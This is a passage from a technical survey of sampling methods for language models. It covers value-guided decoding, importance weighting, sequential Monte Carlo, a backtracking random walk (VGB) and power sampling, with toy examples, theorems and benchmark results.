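If V̂ satisfies the recursion everywhere, its errors on partial responses cancel. V̂ is then the exact expected future potential for the potential φ̂(y) = V̂(y) on complete responses y, so guided decoding samples exactly from p0(y) φ̂(y), divided by its total. The only remaining error is the difference between φ̂ and φ on complete responses. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that if the ratio of φ̂ to φ always lies between 1/κ and κ, the total variation distance from the target is at most the square root of 2 log κ. This bound does not depend on the response length. For κ = 1.1 the bound is 0.44,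 but a direct calculation shows that the distance is at most 0.05.

Suppose that, for texts without a c, φ̂ is 1.1 if the final letter is an a and 1 otherwise. The exact V for φ̂ gives a and b equal values at every position before the last, so guided decoding raises the probability of a relative to b only in the last step. The total variation is 0.024 at every length.

One way to guarantee the recursion is to train a next-token model p̃ and define the estimate through it:

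V̂(xt) = V̂(x) × p̃(t | x) / p0(t | x)

The average of V̂(xt) under the base model is then V̂(x), because the probabilities of p̃ sum to one. Rohatgi and colleagues call this an implicit value function and cite experiments in which such estimates guided the choice of individual tokens better than separately trained estimates did. They offer their theorem as an explanation.

But guided decoding with this V̂ is the same as sampling from p̃, so the difficult part becomes training p̃. The theorem also does not guarantee that κ stays small for long responses. V̂(y) is a product of one ratio per token, and if each ratio is 1 per cent too high, the product is too high by a factor of 2.7 after 100 tokens. Because V̂ is consistent, guided decoding adds no errors to those that remain in φ̂ after training.

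Most estimates satisfy the recursion only approximately. Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, measure the discrepancy with the Bellman error, the largest relative difference between V̂(x) and the average of V̂(xt). If this error is at most ε and V̂ equals φ on complete responses, guided decoding over T steps has a total variation distance of at most 2Tε from the target distribution. To guarantee a distance of at most 0.1 over 1,000 steps, ε would have to be at most 0.00005. The bound is often loose. In the letters example, with an error of about 5 per cent, it reaches 1 after ten letters, while the true distance is about 0.06.

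Zhu and Lu also prove a lower bound for every sampler that uses only the base model and V̂. To bring the total variation below one third on all tasks with Bellman error up to ε, such a sampler needs computation at least proportional to (1 + ε)^(2T/3). For T = 1,000, this factor is about 10¹⁴ when ε = 0.05 and about 2 when ε = 0.001. They conclude that efficient sampling in the worst case requires a Bellman error of order 1/T.

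In that worst case, the violations reinforce one another and V̂ drifts further and further from V. In the letters example, they offset one another, and V̂ stays within 10 per cent of V at any length. Nearly satisfying the recursion is therefore different from being close to V, and Zhu and Lu connect these two kinds of accuracy to the training losses. Soft Q-learning reduces violations of the recursion, but many small violations can still add up and leave V̂ far from V. Regression on finished responses brings V̂ closer to V, but even a close estimate can violate the recursion at every step.

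### Error measures that guarantee nothing

Developers who test V̂ usually report its average error on held-out data. Rohatgi and colleagues show that three natural measures of this error can be tiny even when V̂ is useless.

**Additive error** is the difference between V̂ and V, which squared-error regression is meant to reduce. Suppose the base model writes 40 fair bits, and the potential is 1 for one hidden string and 0 for all others. Then V is 2⁻ⁿ on a prefix of the hidden string with n bits to come, and 0 on any other prefix. If V̂ is 0 for the first 20 bits and exact afterwards, its largest error is 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million. But a sampler gets no guidance from V̂ until it has guessed the first 20 bits, which have about a million possible values.

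The error seems small only because V is small. Multiplying φ by one half would halve the additive error without changing the target. Dividing the error by Z removes this dependence on the scale of φ. In the example, Z is 2⁻⁴⁰, so the error is about a million times Z.

**Average ratio under the base model.** Dividing V̂ by V removes the problem of scale, but the average also depends on which prefixes the test includes. In a second 40-bit example, a response has a positive potential only if its first 20 bits are zeros. Its potential is then 2⁻²⁰, plus 1 if the last 20 bits match a hidden string. The one matching response has about half of the target's probability. Suppose V̂ is exact for the first 20 bits but does not depend on the hidden string afterwards.

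The base model begins with 20 zeros only once in a million attempts, so the prefixes with wrong estimates hardly affect the mean of V/V̂, which exceeds 1 by at most one in a million. A sampler that follows V̂ always begins with 20 zeros and then has no information about the rest. For at least one hidden string, it produces the matching response with probability at most one in a million, while the target distribution gives that response a probability of about one half.

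This is common in practice because held-out responses normally come from the base model, while V̂ is meant to steer the sampler toward text the base model rarely writes.

**Mean squared error of log values.** Comparing W = β log V with its estimate does not solve both problems either, even when the squared error is averaged over prefixes from the target as well as the base model. In one counterexample, responses are 100 bits long. The base model begins with 0 once in 100 million attempts, and each later bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The target begins with 0 half of the time and then follows a hidden string almost without error. After a first bit of 1, the target's later bits are also equally likely to be 0 or 1.

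Suppose the estimate is correct after a 1. After a 0, it returns the value of the matching prefix, whether or not the later bits match. The base model almost never begins with 0, and the target almost always follows the hidden string after a 0, so wrong estimates are extremely rare under both. W lies between 0 and 1 here, and its root mean squared error is below 0.001. But the estimate is the same for every continuation after a 0, so it gives no information about the hidden string. No sampler that relies on it can find the response that makes up almost half of the target.

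The errors are all at prefixes that a good sampler should avoid. These prefixes have low true value, so they rarely appear in samples from the target, and averaging the error over those samples does not reveal that their estimated values are too high.

The last two results concern samplers without access to the true potential. A program with access could in principle find the hidden string by checking finished responses, but Rohatgi and colleagues expect that the search would still be very long.

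A more demanding test averages both V̂/V and V/V̂ over prefixes from the target. The first average equals the mean of V̂ under the base model, divided by Z, so it becomes large when V̂ is too high for many bad prefixes. The second becomes large when V̂ is too low for good ones. For the case where both averages are small, Rohatgi and colleagues prove a guarantee for a sampler that can remove tokens, but guided decoding can still fail. In the letters example, both averages are at most 1.1.

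### Accuracy of trained estimates

These examples show what can go wrong, but measuring how far a trained V̂ is from V is harder. If a prefix leads to success 6 times in 10,000, estimating its V to within about 10 per cent takes roughly 170,000 continuations. Rohatgi and colleagues therefore trained estimates for tasks small enough to check, with 5 to 10 letters, 32 to 50 bits, or 17 bracket symbols. Their results confirm the mechanism but do not measure the error in a solution with thousands of tokens.

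*Improving Constrained Generation in Language Models via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Kim, Nam and Lee, 2025) tests guided decoding on a target that the base model rarely reaches. The base model has 33 million parameters and writes children's stories, and the potential is a classifier's probability that a story is toxic. Rejection sampling with this potential accepted 0.99 per cent of the stories, with an average toxicity of 0.38. Raising the probability to the tenth power increased the average toxicity to 0.91 but reduced the acceptance rate to 0.06 per cent.

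For the second target, they trained a small network with contrastive twist learning. The KL divergence of guided decoding from the target, averaged over target responses, was 7.97, so a typical target story was about 2,900 times less probable under guided decoding than under the target.

Kim, Nam and Lee then changed the base model to make good responses less rare. They generated stories using V̂, trained the base model on them, and trained a new V̂ for the resulting model pₙ. To keep the original target, they replaced the potential with p0(y) φ(y) / pₙ(y). The divergence fell to 7.03 after one round and to 7.02 after a second, which still corresponds to a factor of about 1,100. The base model and the network for V̂ were both very small, so these figures do not predict the accuracy of larger ones. But they show that V̂ can remain very inaccurate when good responses are rare, which is also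 when rejection sampling is too slow to replace it.

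## Correcting the estimates with the final score

A program can sample accurately even when V̂ is inaccurate. It can use V̂ to choose which prefixes to extend, then use the true potential φ of the finished responses to correct how often it returns each one.

In the toy model with the hard potential, V̂(A) was 0.2 instead of 0.1, and V̂(B) was correct at 0.9. Guided decoding then produced "A, good" with probability 0.471 and "B, good" with probability 0.529, while the target probabilities are 0.308 and 0.692. If q(y) is the probability that guided decoding produces y, the importance weights p0(y)φ(y)/q(y) are 0.08/0.471 = 0.17 for "A, good" and 0.18/0.529 = 0.34 for "B, good", so each "B, good" sample counts twice as much as an "A, good" sample. Multiplying each probability by its weight gives 0.08 and 0.18, and dividing these by their sum, 0.26, gives the target probabilities.

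This works for any V̂ that is positive wherever V is positive. If a bad estimate makes q(y) too large, the response is sampled too often, but its weight is smaller by the same factor.

### Weighting whole responses

The simplest correction is importance resampling with N guided responses. The share of "A, good" falls from 0.471 for N = 1 to 0.388 for N = 2, 0.345 for N = 4 and 0.317 for N = 16.

If the largest weight is known, rejection sampling removes the remaining error. The program accepts every "B, good" response and half of the "A, good" responses. It needs 1.31 draws on average, compared with 3.85 when it draws from the base model, so even a V̂ that is wrong by a factor of two for A cuts the number of draws by about two-thirds.

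Zhu and Lu use Metropolis–Hastings instead, with guided decoding as the proposal. The acceptance probability is the new response's weight divided by the old one's, capped at 1. A proposed "B, good" always replaces "A, good", while a proposed "A, good" replaces "B, good" half of the time.

All three corrections work less well on longer texts. In the letters example, V̂ is 10 per cent too high after every a, so the weight of a text with k a's is proportional to 1.1⁻ᵏ, and k varies more in longer texts. A common measure of the lost efficiency is the average squared weight divided by the square of the average weight, which is roughly the number of guided samples needed to match one exact sample. It is 1.25 for 100 letters, 9.7 for 1,000 and about 7 billion for 10,000. The program computes the weights only after writing thousands of letters with too many a's, and it can't repair them without a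 lot more computation.

### Sequential Monte Carlo

Sequential Monte Carlo makes the correction in small steps while the responses are being generated. Loula and colleagues used it in their experiments with partial code, and Zhao and colleagues combine it with a learned V̂. The program keeps N partial responses, called particles, and repeats these steps.

1. Extend each particle x by a token t from a proposal q(t | x), which can be the base model or guided decoding.
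2. Give the extended particle the weight p0(t | x)/q(t | x) × V̂(xt)/V̂(x).
3. Draw N particles from the current ones, with replacement, with probability proportional to weight. Particles with high weights tend to be copied and those with low weights tend to disappear.

For the first token, the program uses 1 as the estimate for the empty prefix. For the last token, it uses φ(y) in place of V̂(xt). It then returns one finished response, chosen with probability proportional to its last weight.

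Suppose four particles in the toy model use the base model as their proposal, and their first tokens are A, A, A and B. Their weights are 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.9, so each new particle is a copy of B with probability 0.6. Suppose resampling produces two copies of A and two of B. If both A's end badly and both B's end well, the final weights are 0, 0, 1/0.9 and 1/0.9, and the program returns "B, good". If one of the A's had ended well, its weight would have been 1/0.2 = 5, compared with 1.11 for each "B, good". The large weight compensates for the small number of A's that survive the first resampling. If V̂(A) were higher, more A's would survive and each good one would have a smaller final weight.

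Guided decoding is a better proposal if the program has enough compute to evaluate V̂ for every candidate token. The weight is then the sum of p0(t | x)V̂(xt) over all tokens, divided by V̂(x), and doesn't depend on which token the program drew. Zhao and colleagues show that no other proposal gives a weight with lower variance at a single step. If V̂ satisfies the recursion, every weight after the first step is 1 and resampling is unnecessary. In the toy model, the second weight is 0.1/0.2 = 0.5 after A and 0.9/0.9 = 1 after B.

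Timing matters a lot in the letters example. With guided proposals, the weight at each step depends only on the previous letter, so the program removes surplus a's one letter after they appear. With 100 particles, the probability of an a is about 0.5002 instead of 0.524. At 10,000 letters, the total variation distance from the target is about 0.02, compared with 0.98 for guided decoding alone.

A disadvantage of resampling is that copies share their beginning, so after many rounds all the particles may descend from a single early prefix. Programs therefore often resample only when the weights have become uneven, and multiply each particle's weights together in between.

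### Why the estimate of Z is unbiased

Sequential Monte Carlo also estimates the normalising constant Z. The program averages the particles' weights at each step and multiplies these averages together to get the estimate, Ẑ. In the run above, the averages were 0.375 and 0.556, so Ẑ = 0.208, while Z is 0.26. The expected value of Ẑ is exactly Z, no matter how inaccurate V̂ is.

We can give each of the N starting particles a credit of 1/N and multiply it by the particle's weight at every step. Resampling replaces these unequal credits with equal ones that have the same total. The expected number of copies of a particle with weight w is w divided by the average weight, and each copy's credit is the particle's credit before weighting times the average weight. The average weight cancels when these are multiplied, so resampling leaves the expected credit of every prefix unchanged.

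Extending x by t multiplies its expected credit by

q(t | x) × p0(t | x)/q(t | x) × V̂(xt)/V̂(x) = p0(t | x) × V̂(xt)/V̂(x)

Over a whole response, the intermediate estimates cancel, leaving φ(y) from the last step. The expected credit of y is therefore p0(y)φ(y). Summing this over all responses gives Z, so the total credit in a run, Ẑ, has expected value Z.

The returned response is still biased for finite N. In a given run, the credit of y is Ẑ times the probability of picking y at the end. This product has the right average over runs, but the program picks y with that probability alone, so runs with a low Ẑ count as much as runs with a high one, although they found less of the target. Golowich and colleagues prove that the total variation distance between the output distribution and the target is at most the average of |Ẑ − Z| divided by 2Z, so the bias vanishes as Ẑ converges to Z.

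The program restores the missing factor by keeping a run with probability proportional to Ẑ and starting again otherwise. If Ẑ never exceeded a known limit, the output would be exact. If V̂ is within a constant factor of V everywhere, the error of this version falls exponentially with the number of particles.

Without the remedy, the bias remains even if V̂ equals V. In an example from Golowich and colleagues, the base model writes fair bits and every 1 doubles the potential, so the target writes a 1 with probability 2/3. With ten particles and base-model proposals, sequential Monte Carlo writes a 1 with probability 0.651, because the program divides each particle's weight by a total that includes the particle itself. The more 1s a batch contains, the smaller the advantage of each. The total variation distance from the target is about 0.13 for 100 bits and 0.89 for 10,000. Guided decoding,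 which uses a single response, is exact in this case.

### Bounds on log Z as a test

Outside toy models, nobody knows the target probabilities, so we can't measure a sampler's error directly. Zhao and colleagues measure it indirectly, using the estimates of Z.

The average of a logarithm is never greater than the logarithm of the average. Since Ẑ averages to Z, the average of log Ẑ is a lower bound on log Z. For a single guided response in the toy model, Ẑ is its importance weight, and the lower bound is

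0.471 × log 0.17 + 0.529 × log 0.34 = −1.405

The true value is log 0.26 = −1.347. The gap of 0.058 is the KL divergence of the guided sampler from the target.

The upper bound requires at least one exact sample from the target. For some tasks such samples are easy to get, as in the earlier example where a classifier assigns a star rating to a finished review. The program runs sequential Monte Carlo again, but makes one particle follow the exact sample and keeps at least one copy of it at every resampling. The average of log Ẑ over such runs is at least log Z. With a single response in the toy model, this means averaging over the target:

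0.308 × log 0.17 + 0.692 × log 0.34 = −1.292

The gap is 0.055, which is the KL divergence in the other direction.

With several particles, the gaps are KL divergences between two distributions over everything that happens in a run, including the resampling. They are upper limits on the divergences for the returned response. The sampler is therefore close to the target if the two bounds nearly coincide, but it may or may not be close if they are far apart.

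The lower bound alone can be misleading. Suppose V̂(A) is correct at 0.1, but V̂(B) is 0.0001. Guided decoding then chooses B about once in 4,000 attempts, so there is a 78 per cent chance that a thousand samples include no B. In that case every sample gives the same estimate, 0.08, and the estimates look stable even though the sampler is missing 69 per cent of the target. An exact sample will probably begin with B and have a weight of about 720, which raises the upper bound to 3.8, compared with −2.5 for the lower bound.

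The same quantities can test a fine-tuned model, since the KL divergence between any model and the target can be calculated from log Z and the average log-ratio of probabilities. Zhao and colleagues recommend measuring the divergence in both directions. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises the divergence of the model from the target, which can stay small when the model omits some kinds of good response, even though the divergence of the target from the model becomes large.

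"Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo" (2024) reports that sequential Monte Carlo with a learned V̂ was effective for sampling undesirable outputs from a pretrained model, writing reviews with a chosen sentiment and filling in missing text. Resampling alone, with the base model as the proposal, could come close to the target distribution but sometimes needed many particles.

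Golowich and colleagues decided against this test in their experiments because the gap is only an upper limit and doesn't allow a comparison with methods such as best-of-N. They also expected to have too few particles to get very close to the target, so the bounds would have been far apart.

### A walk that can delete tokens

Rohatgi and colleagues' method, VGB (value-guided sampling with backtracking), corrects V̂ using a single partial response that can lose tokens as well as gain them. It treats the prefixes as a tree. The empty prefix is the root, each prefix has one branch for every possible next token, and the complete responses are the leaves.

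At a prefix x, the program assigns a number to each possible move:

- deleting the last token has the number V̂(x)
- adding the token t has the number p0(t | x)V̂(xt)

The program divides these numbers by their total and uses the results as probabilities to draw a move. At the root it can only add, and at a leaf it can only delete. The estimate at a leaf is the true potential φ(y). At each step the program stays where it is with probability 1/2, which prevents the walk from alternating forever between even and odd lengths.

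With V̂(A) = 0.2, the walk moves from the root to A with probability 0.471, the same as in guided decoding. At A, deleting has weight 0.2 and the good ending has weight 0.1, so the walk goes back twice as often as it goes on. At B, both weights are 0.9, so it is equally likely to do either. The overestimate sends the walk to A too often, but the walk then tends to go back because the good ending's weight is lower than V̂(A).

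#### Why the leaves come out right

To find how much time the walk spends at each prefix in the long run, we multiply all the numbers at x by p0(x), which leaves the probabilities of the moves unchanged. The number for deleting becomes p0(x)V̂(x), and the number for adding t becomes p0(xt)V̂(xt). The number for deleting t from xt is also p0(xt)V̂(xt), so the connection between a prefix and its extension has the same number in both directions.

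A random walk that chooses connections in proportion to such symmetric numbers spends time at each point in proportion to the sum of the numbers on that point's connections. If the walk has this distribution, it moves along each connection equally often in both directions, so the distribution doesn't change. A leaf is a complete response y and has only one connection, whose number is p0(y)φ(y). In the long run, the walk therefore spends time at each complete response in proportion to its target probability, whatever the estimates at shorter prefixes, as long as they don't make the response unreachable.

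| Place | Sum of the numbers on its connections | Long-run share of time |
|---|---|---|
| Root | 0.16 + 0.18 = 0.34 | 28% |
| A | 0.16 + 0.08 = 0.24 | 20% |
| B | 0.18 + 0.18 = 0.36 | 30% |
| A, good | 0.08 | 7% |
| B, good | 0.18 | 15% |

Changing V̂(A) would alter the first two rows, but the last two would stay in the ratio 4 to 9.

V̂ does affect the speed of the walk. If V̂(A) were 0.001, the walk would move from the root to A only once in about 226 attempts. After reaching A, it would visit "A, good" about 100 times on average before returning to the root. The long-run shares would still be correct, but a short walk would usually reach only one of the two responses.

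#### How long the walk takes

Theorem 4.1 of Rohatgi and colleagues limits the time under two conditions. The program must know the true φ for complete responses, and every other estimate must be within a factor of 1 + ε of V. For responses with H steps, a walk whose length is proportional to

H² × (1 + ε)⁴ × log(1/δ)

apart from smaller logarithmic factors, ends at a leaf with probability at least 1/(8(1 + ε)H). Given that it ends at a leaf, the total variation distance from the target is at most δ. The program repeats the walk until it ends at a leaf, which brings the total to about H³ steps. Making the walk stay longer at leaves would reduce this to about H².

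The size of the errors and the length of the response enter this formula as separate factors, so errors no longer accumulate. The letters example satisfies the conditions with ε = 0.1, and the estimate that lags by one token satisfies them with ε = 1. In the second case, the walk can go back once the next bit has revealed a mistake. The analysis extends 1989 work by Alistair Sinclair and Mark Jerrum, who used such a walk to turn approximate counts of solutions into random samples of them.

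Trained estimates rarely satisfy a condition on every prefix. A second theorem requires only that the averages of V̂/V and V/V̂ over target prefixes are at most 1 + ε, and it doesn't require the true φ, but its guarantee is much weaker. For H = 100, ε = 1 and δ = 0.1, it covers responses that make up at least 90 per cent of the target's probability, and the program produces each of them with at least 1/192,000 of its target probability. The required number of steps also grows with the fifth power of H.

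#### Tests of the walk

The experiments stop the walk at the first complete response it reaches. This shortcut saves time, but the theorems do not cover it. In the toy model, the first complete response is "A, good" with probability 0.372. This is closer to the target's 0.308 than guided decoding's 0.471, but more computation would not bring it any closer.

On the letters task with a trained V̂, the walk had a lower KL divergence from the target than guided decoding did, and its advantage grew with length. On the task with blocks of five bits, where V̂ detects failures late, the walk found a successful response faster.

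The next test used the small Transformer that writes balanced brackets. Its training strings had 32 brackets, with square ones four times as common as round ones. Rohatgi and colleagues gave it an opening of 16 round brackets, which was unlike most of its training data, and trained V̂ on 10,000 completions. The comparison methods consider several candidate blocks of tokens at a time and either take the one with the highest V̂ or sample one in proportion to V̂. The researchers tried 25 combinations of block length and number of candidates, with up to 32 candidates. No combination beat the walk on both the share of correct completions and the number of different correct ones. On the 12 unusual openings described earlier, the walk was closer to the target than guided decoding by a rough measure, except when V̂ had very little training. The walk also needed fewer model calls than rejection sampling.

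In the third test, Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, wrote test cases for a Python function that appends an item to a list. Over 20 repetitions with 1,000 valid test cases each, the error in the distribution of lengths was 69.8 for the walk and 92.2 for guided decoding, with standard errors of 8.0 and 6.6. The difference is about twice its standard error, which is moderate evidence of an improvement. Two other differences were within the noise. The share of distinct test cases was 37.4 per cent for the walk and 37.0 per cent for guided decoding, and guided decoding came slightly closer to the right mix of data types.

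The walk can also improve on masking without any training. For sentences of 32 tokens without the letter e, the researchers set V̂ to 0 once an e appeared and otherwise to αⁿ, where n is the number of tokens still to come and α is a guess at the chance that one more token avoids the letter. Guided decoding with this V̂ is ordinary masking for any α, because α cancels between candidates. In the walk, α determines how readily the program deletes tokens. When most of the probability after a prefix belongs to forbidden tokens, the walk tends to delete tokens instead of adding an unlikely word. Over a broad range of α, another language model rated the walk's sentences more coherent than those from masking.

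### How many particles are enough

Sequential Monte Carlo has a guarantee under similar conditions. Golowich and colleagues prove in their paper of March 2026 that with N particles and base-model proposals, the total variation distance from the target is at most

√(H² × C_act × (C_χ² + 1) / N)

Here H is the number of steps, and C_act is the action-level coverage, the largest factor by which the target π raises the probability of a next step. C_χ² measures the error of V̂. For each prefix length, let π̂(x) be p0(x)V̂(x), rescaled to sum to one over prefixes of that length. The chi-squared divergence of π from π̂ is the average of π(x)/π̂(x) over prefixes drawn from the target, minus 1. C_χ² is an upper bound on this divergence for every length. V̂ must equal φ on complete responses.

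In the toy model, the target gives A and B probabilities 0.308 and 0.692, and π̂ gives them 0.471 and 0.529. The divergence is 0.308²/0.471 + 0.692²/0.529 − 1, or about 0.11. It also equals the product of the averages of V̂/V and V/V̂ under the target, minus 1. The condition is therefore closely related to the one in the second theorem about the walk, but the conclusion is stronger because it bounds the total variation distance itself.

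For H = 100, C_act = 2, C_χ² = 1 and an error of at most 0.1, the formula requires

N = 100² × 2 × 2 / 0.1² = 4,000,000

particles, or 400 million steps of generation for one response. Nobody would run this, and the theorem doesn't imply that anybody must. It gives a number of particles that is always sufficient under these conditions. In the example with fair bits, where every 1 doubles the potential, ten particles give an error of 0.13 for 100 bits, while the formula would ask for about 800,000.

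The theorem is more informative about how the required number of particles grows. Doubling the length or halving the permitted error multiplies that number by at most four. Rejection sampling with the same action-level coverage may need 2¹⁰⁰ attempts for 100 steps. The particles can also run in parallel, so the waiting time grows only in proportion to H, whereas the walk must make its moves one at a time.

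A few target prefixes whose estimates are far too low can make the chi-squared divergence very large. A refined version of the theorem counts such prefixes only by their probability under the target. If V̂ nearly eliminates one in a thousand of the target's responses, the error grows by about a thousandth for each prefix length affected.

Part of the required number of particles is due to competition between them, which Golowich and colleagues remove with a variant called SMC-RS. It repeatedly picks a random particle x from the previous round, extends it by a token t from the base model, and accepts the result with probability proportional to V̂(xt)/V̂(x), until it has accepted N extended particles. With one particle, this is guided decoding. If V̂ equals V, SMC-RS is exact for any N. For 100 letters in the letters example and an error of 0.1, the first theorem requires 1.5 million particles,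 and the theorem for SMC-RS requires about 2,200.

#### Estimates that almost satisfy the recursion

Zhu and Lu (February 2026) instead start from the Bellman error, the amount by which V̂ violates the recursion. They prove that no sampler can be efficient on all tasks unless this error is of order 1/T, where T is the number of steps. They also prove that when the error is this small, the computation sequential Monte Carlo needs grows only polynomially with T.

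The critical size for the Bellman error is 1/T because of how the importance weights are formed. The weight of a guided response is, up to a constant, a product of T factors, each of which differs from 1 by about the Bellman error. With an error of 1/T, the product stays within a factor of about 2.7 of 1, however long the response is. With an error of 0.05 and 1,000 steps, the product could reach 10²¹.

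Let L be the largest factor by which V̂ can change in a single step, up or down. For an error of at most δ, their limits on the work are proportional to

- L⁶T²/δ for sequential Monte Carlo with base-model proposals
- LT³, apart from logarithmic factors, for guided decoding corrected by Metropolis–Hastings

The second limit depends on δ only through a logarithm, so high accuracy requires much less computation. Reducing the error tenfold multiplies the first limit by ten but adds only a fixed number of proposals to the second. VGB has the same limit as the Metropolis–Hastings method, but its fast implementation requires rough estimates of L and the Bellman error.

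These conditions are stricter than those of the March theorem. A hard potential violates them because V̂ drops to 0 on a rejected response, which makes L infinite. The letters example also violates them for long texts, but V̂ stays close enough to V that both the walk and the particles work well on it.

### The cost of not looking ahead

All these guarantees require more work per token as responses get longer. Golowich and colleagues prove that some of this growth is unavoidable for methods they call myopic. A myopic method chooses its particles at each length using only the estimates for prefixes up to that length, and every particle must extend one from the previous round. Sequential Monte Carlo and SMC-RS are both myopic.

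The proof begins with an estimate, V̂, that lags by one step. Under the target, each bit has a hidden value that is more likely, but V̂ gives that value only after the next bit is sampled. A single particle has to sample each bit without this information, so it does no better than chance.

Two particles could avoid this by trying both values and waiting. The construction for two particles therefore makes them wait for a whole block of bits, and fills the block with copies of the one-particle problem. If the particles try different values for the first bit of the block, each faces this inner problem alone and fails. If they share a value, they solve the inner problem together but have only guessed the outer one. Repeating the construction makes three particles fail, then four, and so on, with much longer responses each time.

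The theorem shows that log H / (4 log log H) particles are not enough for very long responses, even if C_act is 2 and every estimate is within a factor of about 20 of V. On some task, the method will then almost always miss a set of responses with at least half of the target's probability. The formula gives only 1.3 particles for a million steps, so the theorem has no direct consequence for practical lengths. But it does rule out any myopic method that works at every length with a fixed number of particles.

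VGB is not myopic in this sense, because it returns to earlier tokens after seeing later estimates. But it is closely related to particle methods. Suppose a particle method independently gives each particle a random number of extensions, and guided decoding draws each extension. Golowich and colleagues prove that, for a suitable distribution of that number, the collection of all particles has the same distribution as the collection of prefixes the walk visits between returns to its start. In the toy model, the walk makes 0.5 extensions on average from A before it goes back, and 1 from B. These averages equal the weights that sequential Monte Carlo with guided proposals assigns. The walk therefore does sequentially what this particle method does in parallel, with no fixed limit on the number of particles. It is an open question whether any method can succeed with substantially fewer than H²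 evaluations.

### An experiment with a known target

Testing whether C_act and the accuracy of V̂ predict the error in real language models requires a target that can be sampled exactly and whose V can be computed exactly. Golowich and colleagues therefore use Qwen3-0.6B with one prompt as the base model and the same network with another prompt as the target. The potential is the probability of the response under the second prompt divided by its probability under the first. V is then the same ratio for the prefix, which can be computed with two evaluations of the network.

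Their first experiment varies only V̂. Both prompts ask for the same short story, so the base model is already the target and V is 1 everywhere. Each of 50 versions of V̂ favours a different style, such as that of a news article, strongly at the beginning and not at all by the last token. V̂ can therefore only make sampling worse, and the experiment tests how well the final potential corrects for it. With 32 particles and 64 tokens, the sampling error was larger for estimates that were further from V. The correlation between the error and the KL divergence of the target from π̂, measured halfway through the text, was 0.81.

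The second experiment used the exact V and varied the target prompt. C_act is far too large to compute for real models, so the experiment used the average KL divergence per token between the two prompts instead, which also correlated clearly with the error. A third experiment increased the number of particles from 2 to 128. Sequential Monte Carlo improved steadily and had a lower error than both guided decoding and best-of-N.

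These results support using the quantities in the theorems, but they do not test the formula. The measured error compares the tokens' average log-probabilities under the two prompts, and these averages can be the same for two different distributions. The chi-squared divergences were also much larger than the number of particles, so the formula gives an uninformative limit above 1. Resampling with V̂ still helped, so the theorems explain only part of its benefit. On mathematics problems, a larger chi-squared divergence was even associated with more correct answers in many cases.

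## Whether sampling the target more faithfully gives better responses

Users who only want a correct answer care about the share of responses that are correct. This share depends on how closely the sampler matches the target π and on how often responses drawn from π are correct.

The share of correct responses from a sampler differs from the share under π by at most the total variation distance between the sampler's distribution and π. If a hard potential identifies correct responses without error, every response drawn from π is correct, and a sampler within 0.05 of π is right at least 95 per cent of the time. But a sampler can also be right when it is far from π. In the toy model, masking never returns a bad ending, although its distance from the hard target is 0.49. If π gives some probability to bad responses, as it does for a soft potential, a sampler can do better than its target. In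 the toy model, best-of-16 ends well 99 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for the soft target.

### Particles on mathematics problems

Golowich and colleagues compared sequential Monte Carlo with best-of-N on Math500, a set of 500 competition problems. Qwen2.5-1B-Instruct generated the solutions, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a process reward model for mathematics, supplied V̂. Both methods used 32 responses and returned the finished one with the highest V̂. They differed only in that sequential Monte Carlo copied some partial solutions and dropped others. The researchers ran each method 100 times per problem.

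On the vast majority of problems, sequential Monte Carlo was at least as accurate as best-of-32. The results were similar on the 2024 and 2025 problems from AIME, a harder American mathematics competition. Earlier studies had reported only averages over all problems, which could have hidden many problems on which resampling does harm. Both methods generated the same number of responses but did not use the same amount of computation, because sequential Monte Carlo also has to score unfinished solutions.

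This is good evidence that V̂ is useful on prefixes, but it doesn't show that the gain comes from being closer to π, because a program that returns the highest-scoring particle is no longer designed to sample from π. A second experiment tested this on ten of the Math500 problems. The researchers varied a parameter λ of the process reward model, where a larger λ makes the model's probabilities more extreme, and had the program return a random particle instead of the best one. For each λ, they estimated the chi-squared divergence of the target from π̂, the distribution that V̂ implies over prefixes. Larger divergences often went with higher accuracy, the opposite of what they expected from their theory.

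This can happen in the toy model. Suppose that setting λ = 2 squares the odds of success estimated by V̂, changing them from 1:9 to 1:81 for A and from 9:1 to 81:1 for B. The program uses these estimates to choose the first token, and the base model writes the ending.

| Estimates | First token is A | Good endings | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact (0.1 and 0.9) | 31% | 65% | 0 |
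| λ = 2 (0.012 and 0.988) | 5% | 86% | 1.5 |

The exaggerated estimates are further from V, but they avoid the approach that usually fails. A perfect judge at the last step would bring both rows to 100 per cent, but in the experiment only the process reward model scored the finished solutions.

Golowich and colleagues suspect the same mechanism. A larger λ removes incorrect partial solutions more effectively, but it can also remove whole groups of correct ones, which makes the divergence very large. They conclude that a theory of accuracy on such problems should be based on whether a sampler covers some part of the target, not whether it matches all of it. Ten problems are too few to show how general the pattern is.

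### The case for power sampling

The dispute about power sampling depends on the same distinction. The power distribution's potential comes from the model's own probabilities, not from a judge, so whether the target gives better responses than the base model has to be tested. In the toy model it doesn't, since α = 2 lowers the share of good endings from 26 to 7 per cent.

Karan and Du claimed in 2025 that real models are different, and that sampling from the power distribution, with no training, nearly matches reinforcement learning. They used α = 4 and compared the results with models trained by reinforcement learning on similar problems. The table gives the percentage of MATH500 problems solved in one attempt.

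| Model | Base model | Low temperature | Power sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |

On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, power sampling with Qwen2.5-7B solved 62.2 per cent, compared with 56.1 per cent for the trained model. The largest difference on that benchmark was for Phi-3.5-mini, with 73.2 per cent for power sampling and 13.4 per cent for the trained model. That difference is weak evidence about power sampling, because training had lowered the model's score from 21.3 to 13.4 per cent.

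Sampling at low temperature alone accounts for about 60 to 80 per cent of the improvement on MATH500. This method doesn't sample from the power distribution, so a closer match to that distribution can explain at most the remaining 3 to 8 percentage points.

Karan and Du's Metropolis–Hastings sampler gained 3 to 4 points of accuracy from the first two rewrites per block of text and up to that much again from the next eight, after which its accuracy levelled off. Ten rewrites took about nine times as many tokens as ordinary generation. Accuracy could have levelled off because the sampler had reached its target distribution or because it had become stuck.

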